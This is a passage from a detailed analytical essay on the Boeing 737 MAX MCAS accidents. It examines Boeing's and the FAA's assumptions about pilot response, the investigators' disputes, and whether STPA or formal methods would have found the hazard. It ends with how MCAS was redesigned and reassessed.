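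Boeing's assumptions also depended on who was flying. JATR found that Boeing had treated the MAX as a replacement for the NG and expected its pilots to have NG experience. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian 302 had gone straight to it as a new pilot. US airlines generally require 1,500 hours of flying experience, while some other countries allow co-pilots with a commercial licence and far fewer hours. JATR also considered Boeing's test pilots unrepresentative of airline pilots. KNKT partly defends their use, since test pilots train to imitate an average crew and the FAA had included airline pilots in its evaluation of training, but test pilots still know what is being tested when they imitate an average crew.

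### Why repeated activation looked harmless

Boeing judged that repeated activations were no worse than one. This holds only if the pilots fully restore the trim after each activation, because any trim error they leave uncorrected adds to the next.

The table gives a simplified example of this. The aircraft starts in trim with 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement available, and MCAS issues commands of up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. The pilot's electric trim moves the stabilizer back at 0.2 degrees per second. The responses are invented, and the calculation ignores changes in speed, which would affect the size of the commands.

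| Pilot's response to each command | Degrees out of trim after 1st command | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th | Stabilizer reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets it finish, then trims for 12.5 seconds | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Never |
| Lets it finish, then trims for 10 seconds | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | On the 5th command |
| Lets it finish, then trims for 6 seconds | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | On the 3rd |
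| Lets it finish, then trims for 3 seconds | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | On the 2nd |
| Interrupts it after 4 seconds, then trims for 3 seconds | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | On the 8th |

In the last row, the pilot meets the 4-second assumption every time. The stabilizer still reaches its limit in about a minute and a half, because each trim input restores 0.6 degrees and each command removes 1.08. Reacting quickly gains time, but safety depends on how much trim the pilot restores.

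Under the original design, three seconds of trim would have fully reversed a command of 0.6 degrees. After Boeing raised the limit, a pilot who trimmed for three seconds each time could run out of stabilizer travel on the second command.

Partial correction also made matters worse, because MCAS issued a new command only after a pilot had used the trim switches. KNKT lists three ways out: pilots could stop using the electric trim, which would leave them with the effect of a single command; trim for long enough to restore the balance; or use the cutout switches. Pilots who did not know about MCAS had no reason to try the first, since trimming is the normal response to a heavy column.

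Boeing's flight tests came close to revealing this problem. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS countering his attempts to trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. The engineer who had asked in 2015 about a single faulty vane saw in the data that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended further investigation. One of the test pilots entered the problem in Boeing's tracking system, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

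Two days after the flight, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle of attack or the Mach number was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That could have been true only of faults the aircraft detected, and the air data unit could not detect a bent or badly calibrated vane. Boeing's specialists went on to discuss the right failure, repeated activation caused by a faulty vane, but they relied on the re-trimming assumption and decided that pilots could manage it with familiar techniques.

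JATR recommended that manufacturers also test what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed, for example when they fail to trim out a malfunction. For the 737 MAX, this test would have required only that a pilot trim for a few seconds at a time.

### The alerts missing from the tests

The NTSB's main criticism is that Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts that a false vane reading would also cause. Boeing tested how pilots responded to one clear problem, then used the results to rate a failure that would give them several at once.

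This matters because a pilot who faces several alerts must decide which to deal with first. The NTSB cites research suggesting that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so they respond late or in the wrong order. It also compares the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. France's accident investigators (the BEA) concluded in 2012, before Boeing first assessed MCAS later that year, that the series of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem or find the right procedure.

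In December 2018, investigators and representatives of the FAA, Boeing and Lion Air used Boeing's simulator to try several versions of the Lion Air failure. KNKT's account of the session makes it possible to compare the effects of the alerts and the stabilizer movement:

| Situation | Unwanted MCAS commands? | Alerts from the false reading? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification tests | Yes | No | Pilots recovered with the column alone |
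| Flaps left extended after take-off | No | Yes | No significant problem |
| Flaps retracted, pilots countered MCAS with trim | Yes | Yes | Flying was harder but the aircraft stayed controllable, and the runaway procedure solved the problem |
| Flaps retracted, short trim inputs, calls from air traffic control | Yes | Yes | Pilots could not hold altitude and struggled to get through the airspeed checklist |

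Pilots coped with the MCAS commands alone and with the alerts alone, but had more difficulty with the two combined, which supports the NTSB's argument. However, the session was not a controlled experiment. The participants knew what had happened to the Lion Air aircraft, and in the last case they deliberately trimmed too little. The loss of altitude therefore shows the effect of trimming too little, but not how often alerts would cause pilots to do so. The checklist provides stronger evidence, because even participants who knew the cause found it hard to work through.

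In a separate test of the control forces, the participants had to pull hard after one MCAS activation. After two full activations without trim correction, one of them called the column "too heavy".

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also recommended that the FAA develop better methods for testing such assumptions. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. For MCAS, Boeing could have started with the alerts triggered by the same faulty vane, since the recommendation does not require testing every possible combination of alerts.

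### The FAA's calculation after the first crash

In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying without a correction to MCAS. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which is meant for safety problems found in service. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the roughly 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this was the forecast with the FAA's emergency directive already in force.

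In outline, such an estimate multiplies the expected number of malfunctions by the proportion that end in a crash and by the deaths per crash. The FAA added five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board. Fifteen crashes at a failure rate of 1 crew in 100 imply about 1,500 unwanted activations over the life of the fleet.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction by July 2019, so the risk in the meantime was much smaller than the total. A rough calculation shows how strongly it depended on the crews. It spreads the predicted crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, which makes 144,000 aircraft-years, and assumes that about 350 aircraft would fly for the seven months until July:

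| Proportion of crews who fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the correction was about 1 in 50. If half of all crews failed, the FAA should have expected about one crash, and Ethiopian 302 crashed in March. The decision to let the aircraft fly therefore depended largely on a crew failure rate that nobody had measured.

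The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the 99% figure a gross overestimate, citing a Boeing test pilot who had responded slowly. The Lion Air flights also cast doubt on the figure, because two crews had faced the malfunction and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. However, neither crew had seen the emergency directive, so the FAA could reasonably hope that later crews would do better.

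JATR gives an example of how a directive may fail to change what pilots do. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. The warning later sounded on a major US airline's 737 while an FAA inspector was in the cockpit, and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually added a briefing before the first flight of the day. JATR suggested such briefings for other urgent changes in procedure, and recommended that the FAA accept much less risk than usual while an aircraft awaits a correction after a fatal crash.

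Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on pilots in an interview with the committee's staff, saying that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. Every airliner relies on its pilots, but the FAA assumed in its calculation that they would reduce the number of crashes by a factor of 100, and it had no data to show that they could.

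### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

The investigators of the second crash agreed that a false vane reading had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down, but they disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause in their final report. The NTSB and the BEA accepted the role of MCAS but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance.

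The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by using the electric trim more fully and controlling the engine thrust. It also blamed the airline for not preparing its pilots to follow the guidance issued after the Lion Air crash. The BEA pointed to the period before the first MCAS command, when the stick shaker was already active and the instruments were unreliable. The flight data partly support these objections. The captain's first trim input lasted only two seconds, and the thrust stayed near the take-off setting while the aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum speed.

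But the same data show that the crew identified the stabilizer as the problem and cut off its motor in less than a minute. Under the directive, they should have left the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. They restored the power only after failing to trim by hand, on an aircraft that was difficult to hold level. MCAS and the recovery procedure had together made their task hard, and an account that mentions only their mistakes leaves this out.

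The two views lead to different remedies. If MCAS alone was responsible, the priority is to change the software and its sensors. If the crew's handling also mattered, airlines need better training in unreliable airspeed and manual trim, and manufacturers need clearer alerts and procedures. Neither view justifies Boeing's original rating. A safety assessment that relies on pilots has to be right about what they will do, even if investigators later conclude that they should have done better. In 2019, the NTSB had itself endorsed the principle that aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences of human error.

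The investigators also disagreed about why the vane had failed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB blamed an impact, probably with a bird. An electrical fault would call for better manufacturing and fault detection, but these would not stop a bird from breaking a vane. In either case, the fail-safe principle required the design to remain safe with a false reading from one side.

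## Would a different method have found the hazard?

Boeing's analysts looked for failures, but MCAS was working on both accident flights. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, had argued for years that the established methods are weak in such cases. Leveson and Thomas (2018) published a handbook seven months before the Lion Air crash. They explain that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed, and they teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such interactions.

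One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software would shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. This was normal for such sensitive sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

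Engineers traditionally analyse the parts of a system separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops connect them. MCAS was part of such a loop. It trimmed nose-down, the pilot trimmed nose-up in response, and the pilot's input reset MCAS so that it could trim nose-down again.

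*An STPA Primer* (2013) explains that software can be perfectly reliable and meet all its requirements, yet be unsafe because the requirements themselves are unsafe. In *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) thought this could be true of MCAS. They had no inside information, but they noticed that Boeing planned to correct the algorithm and did not describe the existing code as faulty. The software might therefore have followed its design exactly, and the requirements might have been at fault. KNKT's description of the logic supports this explanation.

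The MCAS accidents did involve a component failure, though. On each flight, one angle-of-attack vane gave a false reading, and MCAS then did what Boeing had intended. An analyst could have found the hazard either by tracing the effects of a faulty vane or by asking when the intended behaviour would be unsafe.

### STPA's four steps, worked on MCAS

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the handbook's four steps. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss. The simplified example below applies these steps to MCAS. It benefits from knowledge of the accidents, which Boeing's engineers did not have.

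**Losses and hazards.** The losses to prevent are deaths, injuries and the destruction of the aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Two hazards matter here:

- The stabilizer is so far out of trim that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column.
- The aircraft stalls.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint on the design. The first hazard becomes a rule that the stabilizer must never move farther nose-down than the elevators can counter. The rule applies no matter what moved the stabilizer, and analysts don't assign a severity class or a probability at this stage.

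**The control structure.** Analysts next draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. For MCAS it would include these elements:

- The pilots move the elevators with the column and the stabilizer with the trim switches or the hand wheel. They can also cut power to the trim motor. They receive information from the column force, the turning wheel, the displays and the alerts.
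- The flight control computer runs MCAS, which also commands the trim motor. It receives the angle of attack from one vane, through the air data unit. It also receives the Mach number, the flap position and the pilots' use of the trim switches.
- The trim motor moves the stabilizer for both of them.

The pilots and MCAS therefore control the same surface, and no cockpit display shows which of them is moving it. The diagram also shows that MCAS used the same vane to start a command and to check whether the angle had come down afterwards.

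**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type | Nose-down command from MCAS | Pilots' use of the trim and cutout switches |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | MCAS does not trim in a hard manoeuvre near a stall, and the column stays too light | Pilots leave the power on while MCAS keeps trimming on a false reading |
| Given | MCAS trims when the true angle of attack is normal, or when the stabilizer is already far nose-down | Pilots restore the power while the vane still reads high |
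| Too early, too late or out of order | MCAS trims again five seconds after a pilot's input, with the aircraft still out of trim | Pilots cut the power before they have restored the trim |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | MCAS continues after a pilot has pulled the column back | Pilots release the trim switches before they have restored the trim |

Every entry in the right-hand column happened on at least one of the accident flights.

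The first two entries for MCAS call for conflicting designs. If failing to act is the worse danger, MCAS should act when either of two vanes reads high, but if an unwanted command is worse, it should act only when both do. Bergstra and Burgess make this point about proposals to "use both sensors", which mean little until engineers decide which error they need to prevent.

Analysts then develop loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes confused operators, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the possible causes. Much of this work concerns the "process model", the picture of the aircraft on which a pilot or computer bases its commands. An unsafe action may be a reasonable response to an incorrect process model.

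MCAS can issue an unwanted command at a normal angle of attack if the angle-of-attack vane is bent, broken or badly calibrated. Lowering the nose does not correct the false reading. In *Correctness by Construction*, a 2020 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor argues that simulating such a vane would have shown Boeing that MCAS would trim repeatedly until the stabilizer reached its limit.

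Another participant in the discussion thought that repeated tests of the software might have revealed the hazard. Ferrell (2020) replied that testing the software in isolation probably would not have, because the hazard involved the vane, the software and the pilot's resets together. The STPA diagram contains all three.

Pilots can follow their training and still not use the cutout switches to turn off power to the stabilizer trim motor. They have a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but trim that stops and starts does not look like a runaway. The displays also suggest an airspeed problem, which has its own checklist.

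### An assumption that nobody wrote down

Rose studied this second scenario in a 2024 MIT thesis, supervised by Leveson. The thesis first applies a related method for investigating accidents, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, to both crashes. This led to four gaps in the industry handbooks ARP4754 and ARP4761:

| Gap in the standards | Its effect in the case of MCAS |
|---|---|
| They do little to integrate human factors into the safety assessment | Boeing used the expected crew response to set the severity class, and the severity class shaped the design |
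| They offer no systematic way to find assumptions that nobody has recognised | Engineers did not ask whether an MCAS malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer |
| They give little guidance on causes other than failures | The repeated commands were intended behaviour |
| They give little help with causes that reinforce or cancel each other | Each trim input by a pilot allowed another MCAS command |

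On the first gap, Rose quotes a statement that the assessment process assumes crews "follow documented procedures in foreseeable operating conditions". An engineer can accept this assumption without asking whether crews in those conditions will be able to recognise which procedure applies.

The second gap produced the thesis's most useful finding about MCAS. Boeing had documented an assumption that pilots would recognise continuous unwanted nose-down trim as a runaway and follow the procedure for it. Boeing also assumed, without documenting it, that a false MCAS activation would always be continuous. But MCAS stopped and started, and the checklist applied when uncommanded movement "occurs continuously". The documented assumption, even if true, did not cover this intermittent movement.

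Rose explains that engineers usually list an assumption because they have some doubt about it. Nobody doubted this assumption, so it was not on the list. ARP4754 requires checks, such as asking whether a requirement contains errors of fact, but a reviewer who shares the mistaken belief will answer "no" in good faith. Rose wants a procedure that takes engineers step by step through what they believe about the system.

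The thesis then applies STPA to the systems involved in the accidents. Rose found that the method helped to check assumptions about pilots, uncover new ones, assess whether intended behaviour was safe, and understand causes that form a loop. But Rose had already analysed both crashes in detail, so the thesis is good evidence that STPA can represent this kind of accident and weaker evidence that an analyst using it in 2016 would have predicted the accident.

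### What a mathematical proof could have caught

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why testing may not be enough. It presents almost the same short program in two languages, written to multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to 30. One version gives the right answer and the other a much smaller, wrong one. A few tests with small numbers could easily miss the difference.

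A proof that the MCAS code met its specification would have been no help, because the code did meet it. But engineers can also try to prove that the specification itself has a safety property. For example, they could require that MCAS never leaves the aircraft more than 2.5 degrees out of trim, however often it activates. A checking tool looks for any sequence of events that breaks such a rule. If the model included a vane stuck at a high reading and a pilot who might trim for any length of time, the tool could find this sequence:

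1. The aircraft is in trim, with 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement available. MCAS uses 2.5 of them.
2. The pilot trims nose-up for one second at 0.2 degrees per second. The aircraft is now 2.3 degrees out of trim.
3. Five seconds later MCAS trims again and uses the remaining 1.9 degrees.

The result depends on what engineers put into the model. If they had included Boeing's assumption that pilots fully restore the trim after every command, the tool would have proved that the rule always holds. The proof would have been correct even though the aircraft was unsafe. Formal methods therefore need a hazard analysis to identify which properties to check and which kinds of behaviour the model must allow.

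*Relational* analysis compares a system receiving accurate sensor readings with the same system receiving corrupted ones, and examines whether the corruption can make a safe system unsafe. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) applies this idea to a simplified MCAS. The researchers judged a full proof of correctness for MCAS to be beyond the tools of the time, but they could study the effect of a faulty vane without a detailed model of how the MAX flies.

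*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, combines formal models with psychology. A simple formal model lists the states a machine can be in and the events that change them. On the MAX, pulling the column back still stopped nose-down trim from the autopilot or the speed trim system, but not from MCAS. Since the pilots could not see which system was in control, they could not predict what pulling the column back would do. An engineer could have found this conflict from the design, without knowing how often vanes fail or how quickly pilots react.

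### How STPA compares with the older methods

Two published comparisons give a more mixed picture of STPA than Leveson and Thomas do. They write that in every comparison, STPA revealed all the causes that the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that researchers often consider the causes found by STPA a superset of those found by reliability-based methods.

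Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, carried out an FMEA of a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. They compared the FMEA with an earlier study's STPA of the same system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

The FMEA in this comparison considered not only broken parts but also software defects, errors at the interfaces between components, and missed time limits. An FMEA this broad can find many of the same causes as STPA, which may explain the overlap. The comparison was qualitative and covered a single system, so it cannot show which method is generally better, but it does contradict the claim that STPA always finds many more causes.

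A more recent comparison concerns a system closely related to MCAS. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, analysed an Indian design that uses angle-of-attack sensors to shake the control column near a stall and, if necessary, push it forward. They applied three methods to it:

| Method | Results | Items that only this method found |
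|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment | 8 failure conditions | 2 |
| Fault tree analysis | 12 minimal cut sets | 3 |
| STPA | 31 unsafe control actions | 9 |

About 70% of the STPA results matched something in the other two analyses. The nine new results involved timing or interactions, such as a late push on the column when the sensor signal keeps dropping out. But the older methods produced five items that STPA did not.

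The totals are not directly comparable, because one failure condition can correspond to several unsafe control actions. The same authors carried out all three analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the next.

The ordinary functional hazard assessment listed an angle-of-attack error that the crew is not told about, and rated it "catastrophic". An existing method was therefore enough to show that such an error is dangerous in a system that can push the nose down, as MCAS can.

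The second detail is one of the safety constraints from the study's STPA, which requires the automation to override the pilot when the pilot's input endangers safety. With a false high angle-of-attack reading, a pilot who is rightly pulling the nose up would appear to be endangering the aircraft. The override would be dangerous without other constraints in the study, which require the system to announce angle-of-attack errors immediately and to check its pitch output against redundant sensors. STPA does not guarantee that every constraint it yields is safe by itself.

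Earlier comparisons with the ARP4761 process favour STPA, but most of them come from STPA's developers or their collaborators. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises many of them. In 2014, researchers from MIT and Honeywell compared the two methods on an aircraft's wheel brakes and concluded that the ARP4761 process did not integrate human factors, had gaps in identifying unsafe software behaviour, and relied on incorrect probabilities in practice. In a 2016 helicopter study by MIT and the University of Alabama, analysts using STPA found hazards that the ARP4761 assessment had wrongly classed as low severity, as Boeing did with MCAS.

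### Predictions made before the event

The obvious objection to any reanalysis of MCAS is that it benefits from hindsight. Appicharla cites the psychologist James Reason's warning that people who know the outcome are tempted to wonder how those involved could have been so blind. The worked example above is open to the same objection, because an analyst who already knows about the five-second pause will make sure to include it.

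According to Boeing's own record, its specialists had already considered repeated activation by a faulty vane without using STPA, and relied on pilots to trim out each command. They would therefore have learned little from the left-hand column of the table of unsafe control actions. They might have learned more from the right-hand column, because analysts have to consider for every continuous action that someone might stop it too soon. The specialists would then have had to think of reasons a pilot might release the trim switches early. Engineers as confident as Boeing's could still have rejected the scenario, but they would have had to do so explicitly.

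Better evidence comes from engine controls, where an STPA described events before they happened. Some airliners have software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground, for example when the crew abandons a take-off. The same command would be disastrous in flight. As with MCAS, a protective function can become dangerous when it acts on incorrect information about the aircraft's state.

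Thomas and Van Houdt describe an STPA, published in 2014, of a Rolls-Royce engine control system. The manufacturer had already designed and reviewed the system and flown it for two years. The analysts found a catastrophic common-cause failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. These findings led to several late design changes.

Other aircraft received similar systems that their manufacturers had assessed only in the standard way. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reports that this function shut down both engines on one aircraft in 2016 and another in 2018. Neither event caused an accident. The second aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. Both events matched flaws that the earlier STPA had identified.

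In a later project sponsored by the FAA, specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, the Brazilian regulator ANAC and the UN's aviation agency ICAO learned STPA and applied it to systems that regulators had already approved. They did not hear about the operational events until they had finished. One of their findings was that three systems, all working normally, would shut down both engines if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

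This evidence answers the hindsight objection better than any reanalysis of MCAS could, because the analysts did not know the outcome. But Thomas co-wrote both the STPA handbook and the two accounts. Also, a method that generates many scenarios will sometimes describe a later event by chance, so its successes are stronger evidence when someone also counts the predicted problems that never occur.

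At the end of the project, the specialists were asked in a survey whether STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice. Of the group, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer, which would fit 16 people, of whom 11 agreed and one disagreed. The "yes" share was the lowest in vanHoudt and Thomas's slides, partly because some participants had missed some of the discussion of the accidents. The specialists had just taken a course on the method. Their opinions carry some weight because most of them had worked in certification, but nobody tested the claim by giving the pre-accident design to analysts who did not know what had happened.

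### Judgement, numbers and effort

STPA also depends on who does it. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that a team normally needs an experienced facilitator, that learning this role typically takes years of practice on large projects, and that personalities and biases affect the results. An organisation without an experienced facilitator may complete the analysis but learn little from it.

Defenders can reply that the older methods have the same weakness. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* (2025) compares FMEA and functional hazard assessment with a newer technique that follows failures from one function to another. It lists both established methods as dependent on the analyst's subjective judgement, and lists neither as able to show the effects of multiple failures or interactions.

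Thomas acknowledged in 2012 that STPA had been used ad hoc, and proposed a more systematic procedure in which the analyst lists the conditions that matter for a command and considers every combination. For MCAS, these could be whether the true angle of attack is high, the flaps are up, the autopilot is on, the stabilizer is already far nose-down and a pilot is trimming. Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations. In half of them the angle of attack is normal, so there is no reason for MCAS to trim. A computer can generate the combinations and check them for conflicts between requirements, but it cannot add a condition that the analyst has left out. An analyst who left out "stabilizer already far nose-down" would have missed the accumulation of nose-down trim.

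STPA also does not supply probabilities, so it cannot show that a failure is rarer than one in a billion flight hours. This is a disadvantage for physical parts with known failure rates. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend using STPA to find unsafe behaviour, functional hazard assessment to rate it and fault trees to calculate probabilities. The lack of probabilities would have mattered less for MCAS. The rate of vane failures was roughly known, but the risk depended mainly on what the pilots would do, and nobody had a reliable figure for that.

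Analysts find it harder to decide which problems to deal with first without probabilities. The Indian study listed 31 unsafe control actions for one system, each with several possible causes, and an analysis of a whole airliner would list far more. Analysts can begin with the worst losses and look for single constraints that cover many causes. If MCAS cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the column, engineers need not rank all the ways a vane might give a false reading.

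It is uncertain how much work STPA would take. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Nanda and colleagues found that STPA required the most modelling effort of their three methods. Thomas and Van Houdt did not try it on a full certification project, so we cannot tell from their results how much work a manufacturer would need to do to analyse an entire aircraft this way.

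### Were the ordinary methods enough?

Many engineers would say that Boeing did not need STPA to find the hazard of relying on a single sensor. An FMEA of the final design would have traced the effect of a falsely high reading from the angle-of-attack vane through to the stabilizer, and a fault tree for "unwanted MCAS command" would have shown that the same fault was enough to cause it. If the hazard had been rated "catastrophic", the fail-safe principle would then have ruled out the design without any calculation.

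The people who looked at MCAS after the first crash needed no special method to see the problem. In November 2018, four months before the second crash, Satcom Guru (2018) described the five-second pause and the bypassed column switch, and warned that MCAS commands combined with other alerts might overwhelm a crew. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) argued that repeated commands gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, and that this should have led to a "hazardous" rating. That reasoning is an ordinary functional hazard assessment that takes the repeated commands into account.

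An FAA safety engineer made a similar claim in a Seattle Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *What the Truth Is*. The engineer was shocked that a critical function used only one angle-of-attack input, and was certain that "6 to 8 of our most experienced engineers" in Seattle would have seen this as a serious flaw. It is easier to be certain after an accident, but angle-of-attack sensors had a long history of failures, and a Boeing engineer had asked about the single vane in 2015.

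The argument is convincing about the sensor, but its weak point is that it requires Boeing to have used the right severity class. The rating depended on what Boeing assumed about pilots, so the engineers would have had to doubt that assumption before they could choose "catastrophic", and the standard process gave them little help with that. STPA examines the pilots' actions as closely as the software's, and the depth of its analysis does not depend on an early severity rating. This is its main advantage in the case of MCAS, and it applies more to the pilots than to the sensor.

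The standard process could also have reached the right rating if Boeing had tested the malfunction with all its alerts and with pilots who trimmed too little. Boeing had access to STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt list a 2014 presentation in which Boeing engineers compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees, found the standard techniques more complex and costly, and chose STPA for some new aircraft systems. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds two years later.

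Boeing would have needed to repeat the analysis after that change, whichever method it used. An STPA that stopped at Revision C of the requirements, as Boeing's safety assessment did, would have described a function limited to about 0.6 degrees per command, and analysts might reasonably have judged several such commands manageable. The results would also have had to reach the people in charge of the design. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX, testified to Congress that he learned only after the Lion Air crash that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

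## How was MCAS redesigned and reassessed?

Boeing began to change the MCAS software soon after the Lion Air crash. The FAA approved the finished redesign on 18 November 2020, twenty months after it grounded the aircraft. Boeing kept MCAS because the MAX would not meet the rules on control-column forces without it, and the company proposed no other way to meet them.

### What the new software does

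The FAA's final review lists the problems that Boeing had to solve. These are the main ones in the flight software, with the change Boeing made for each:

| Problem in the original design | Change |
|---|---|
| One false vane reading could activate MCAS | Each flight control computer compares both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
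| MCAS started again five seconds after each trim input | MCAS acts once per high-angle event and resets only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Repeated commands could leave the elevators too weak to hold the nose up | MCAS switches off if the stabilizer moves too far from where it was when MCAS first acted |
| A fault inside one computer could drive the stabilizer | The two computers check each other's trim commands |
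| AOA DISAGREE worked only with an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX |

The pilots' trim switches now pause MCAS without resetting it. When the pilot releases the switches, MCAS may continue, but only with what remains of its original command. The total command cannot exceed 2.5 degrees, however often the pilot trims.

MCAS also now activates only if the measured angle rises past the threshold after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane had been reading about 75 degrees since shortly after take-off, so this change alone should have prevented the first MCAS command.

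The limit on stabilizer movement is a backup that the FAA does not expect to be needed, because the other changes already prevent repeated commands. Like the constraint in the STPA example, it does not depend on anyone having foreseen why MCAS issued unsafe commands.

The AOA DISAGREE alert has a higher threshold than MCAS and appears only when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. If they differ by 7 degrees, MCAS switches off and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on, but the crew gets no message about the vanes. The differences on the two accident flights, 21 and 59 degrees, would have exceeded both thresholds.

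### Two sensors or three

The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, because the computer cannot determine from two readings alone which one is wrong. With three vanes, it could ignore a reading that differed from the other two and keep operating.

The main benefit of a third sensor is that the function survives a failure. In the earlier toy example, two compared sensors lose the function about once in 50,000 flight hours. Three voting sensors lose it only when two of them fail on the same one-hour flight:

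3 × (1/100,000)² ≈ 1 in 3 billion

Comparing two sensors reduces unwanted commands to about 1 in 10 billion. A vote among three would not improve on this, because two wrong sensors that happened to agree would outvote the correct one.

Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. To handle smaller errors, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its previous result. If one vane is steady at 4 degrees, the other flickers between 2 and 7, and the previous result was 4, the middle value is 4 every time and the flicker has no effect on MCAS.

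When the true angle of attack is rising, the middle value follows the lower of the two vane readings, so MCAS acts only once both vanes read high. A vane that reads slightly too low can therefore delay MCAS. That delay is preferable if an unwanted command is more dangerous than a missing one.

MCAS still relies on a single vane when the air data unit detects an electrical fault in the other and identifies which side has failed. A false reading from the remaining vane could then activate MCAS. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and MCAS could still issue only one command. The FAA also stopped letting airlines dispatch the aircraft when one flight control computer, the speed trim function or its warning light is not working.

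### What the aircraft loses without MCAS

Switching MCAS off whenever the sensors disagree is reasonable only if the aircraft can fly safely without it. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS "minor", a rating that JATR questioned.

The FAA's later tests support Boeing on this point. In flight tests, FAA pilots confirmed that the aircraft could continue and land safely after the whole speed trim system had failed. The aircraft also met the requirements in stall tests with and without MCAS. In simulators, the FAA's training board found no difference in handling between the MAX and the 737 NG in approaches to a stall, steep-bank recoveries and windshear escapes, whether or not MCAS was working.

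Without MCAS, the aircraft can fall short of the required column force in a small part of its flight envelope and still be controllable. The rules are also less strict after a failure. Under 14 CFR 25.672, the aircraft must remain safely controllable, and its stall behaviour must still allow it to continue flying and land.

The tests leave some doubt about whether MCAS might switch off when it is needed. A failed vane is now the most likely reason for MCAS to switch off, and the same failure may also shake the control column and distort the captain's airspeed reading. This may make the crew more likely to fly too slowly, which is when the column's lighter feel without MCAS matters.

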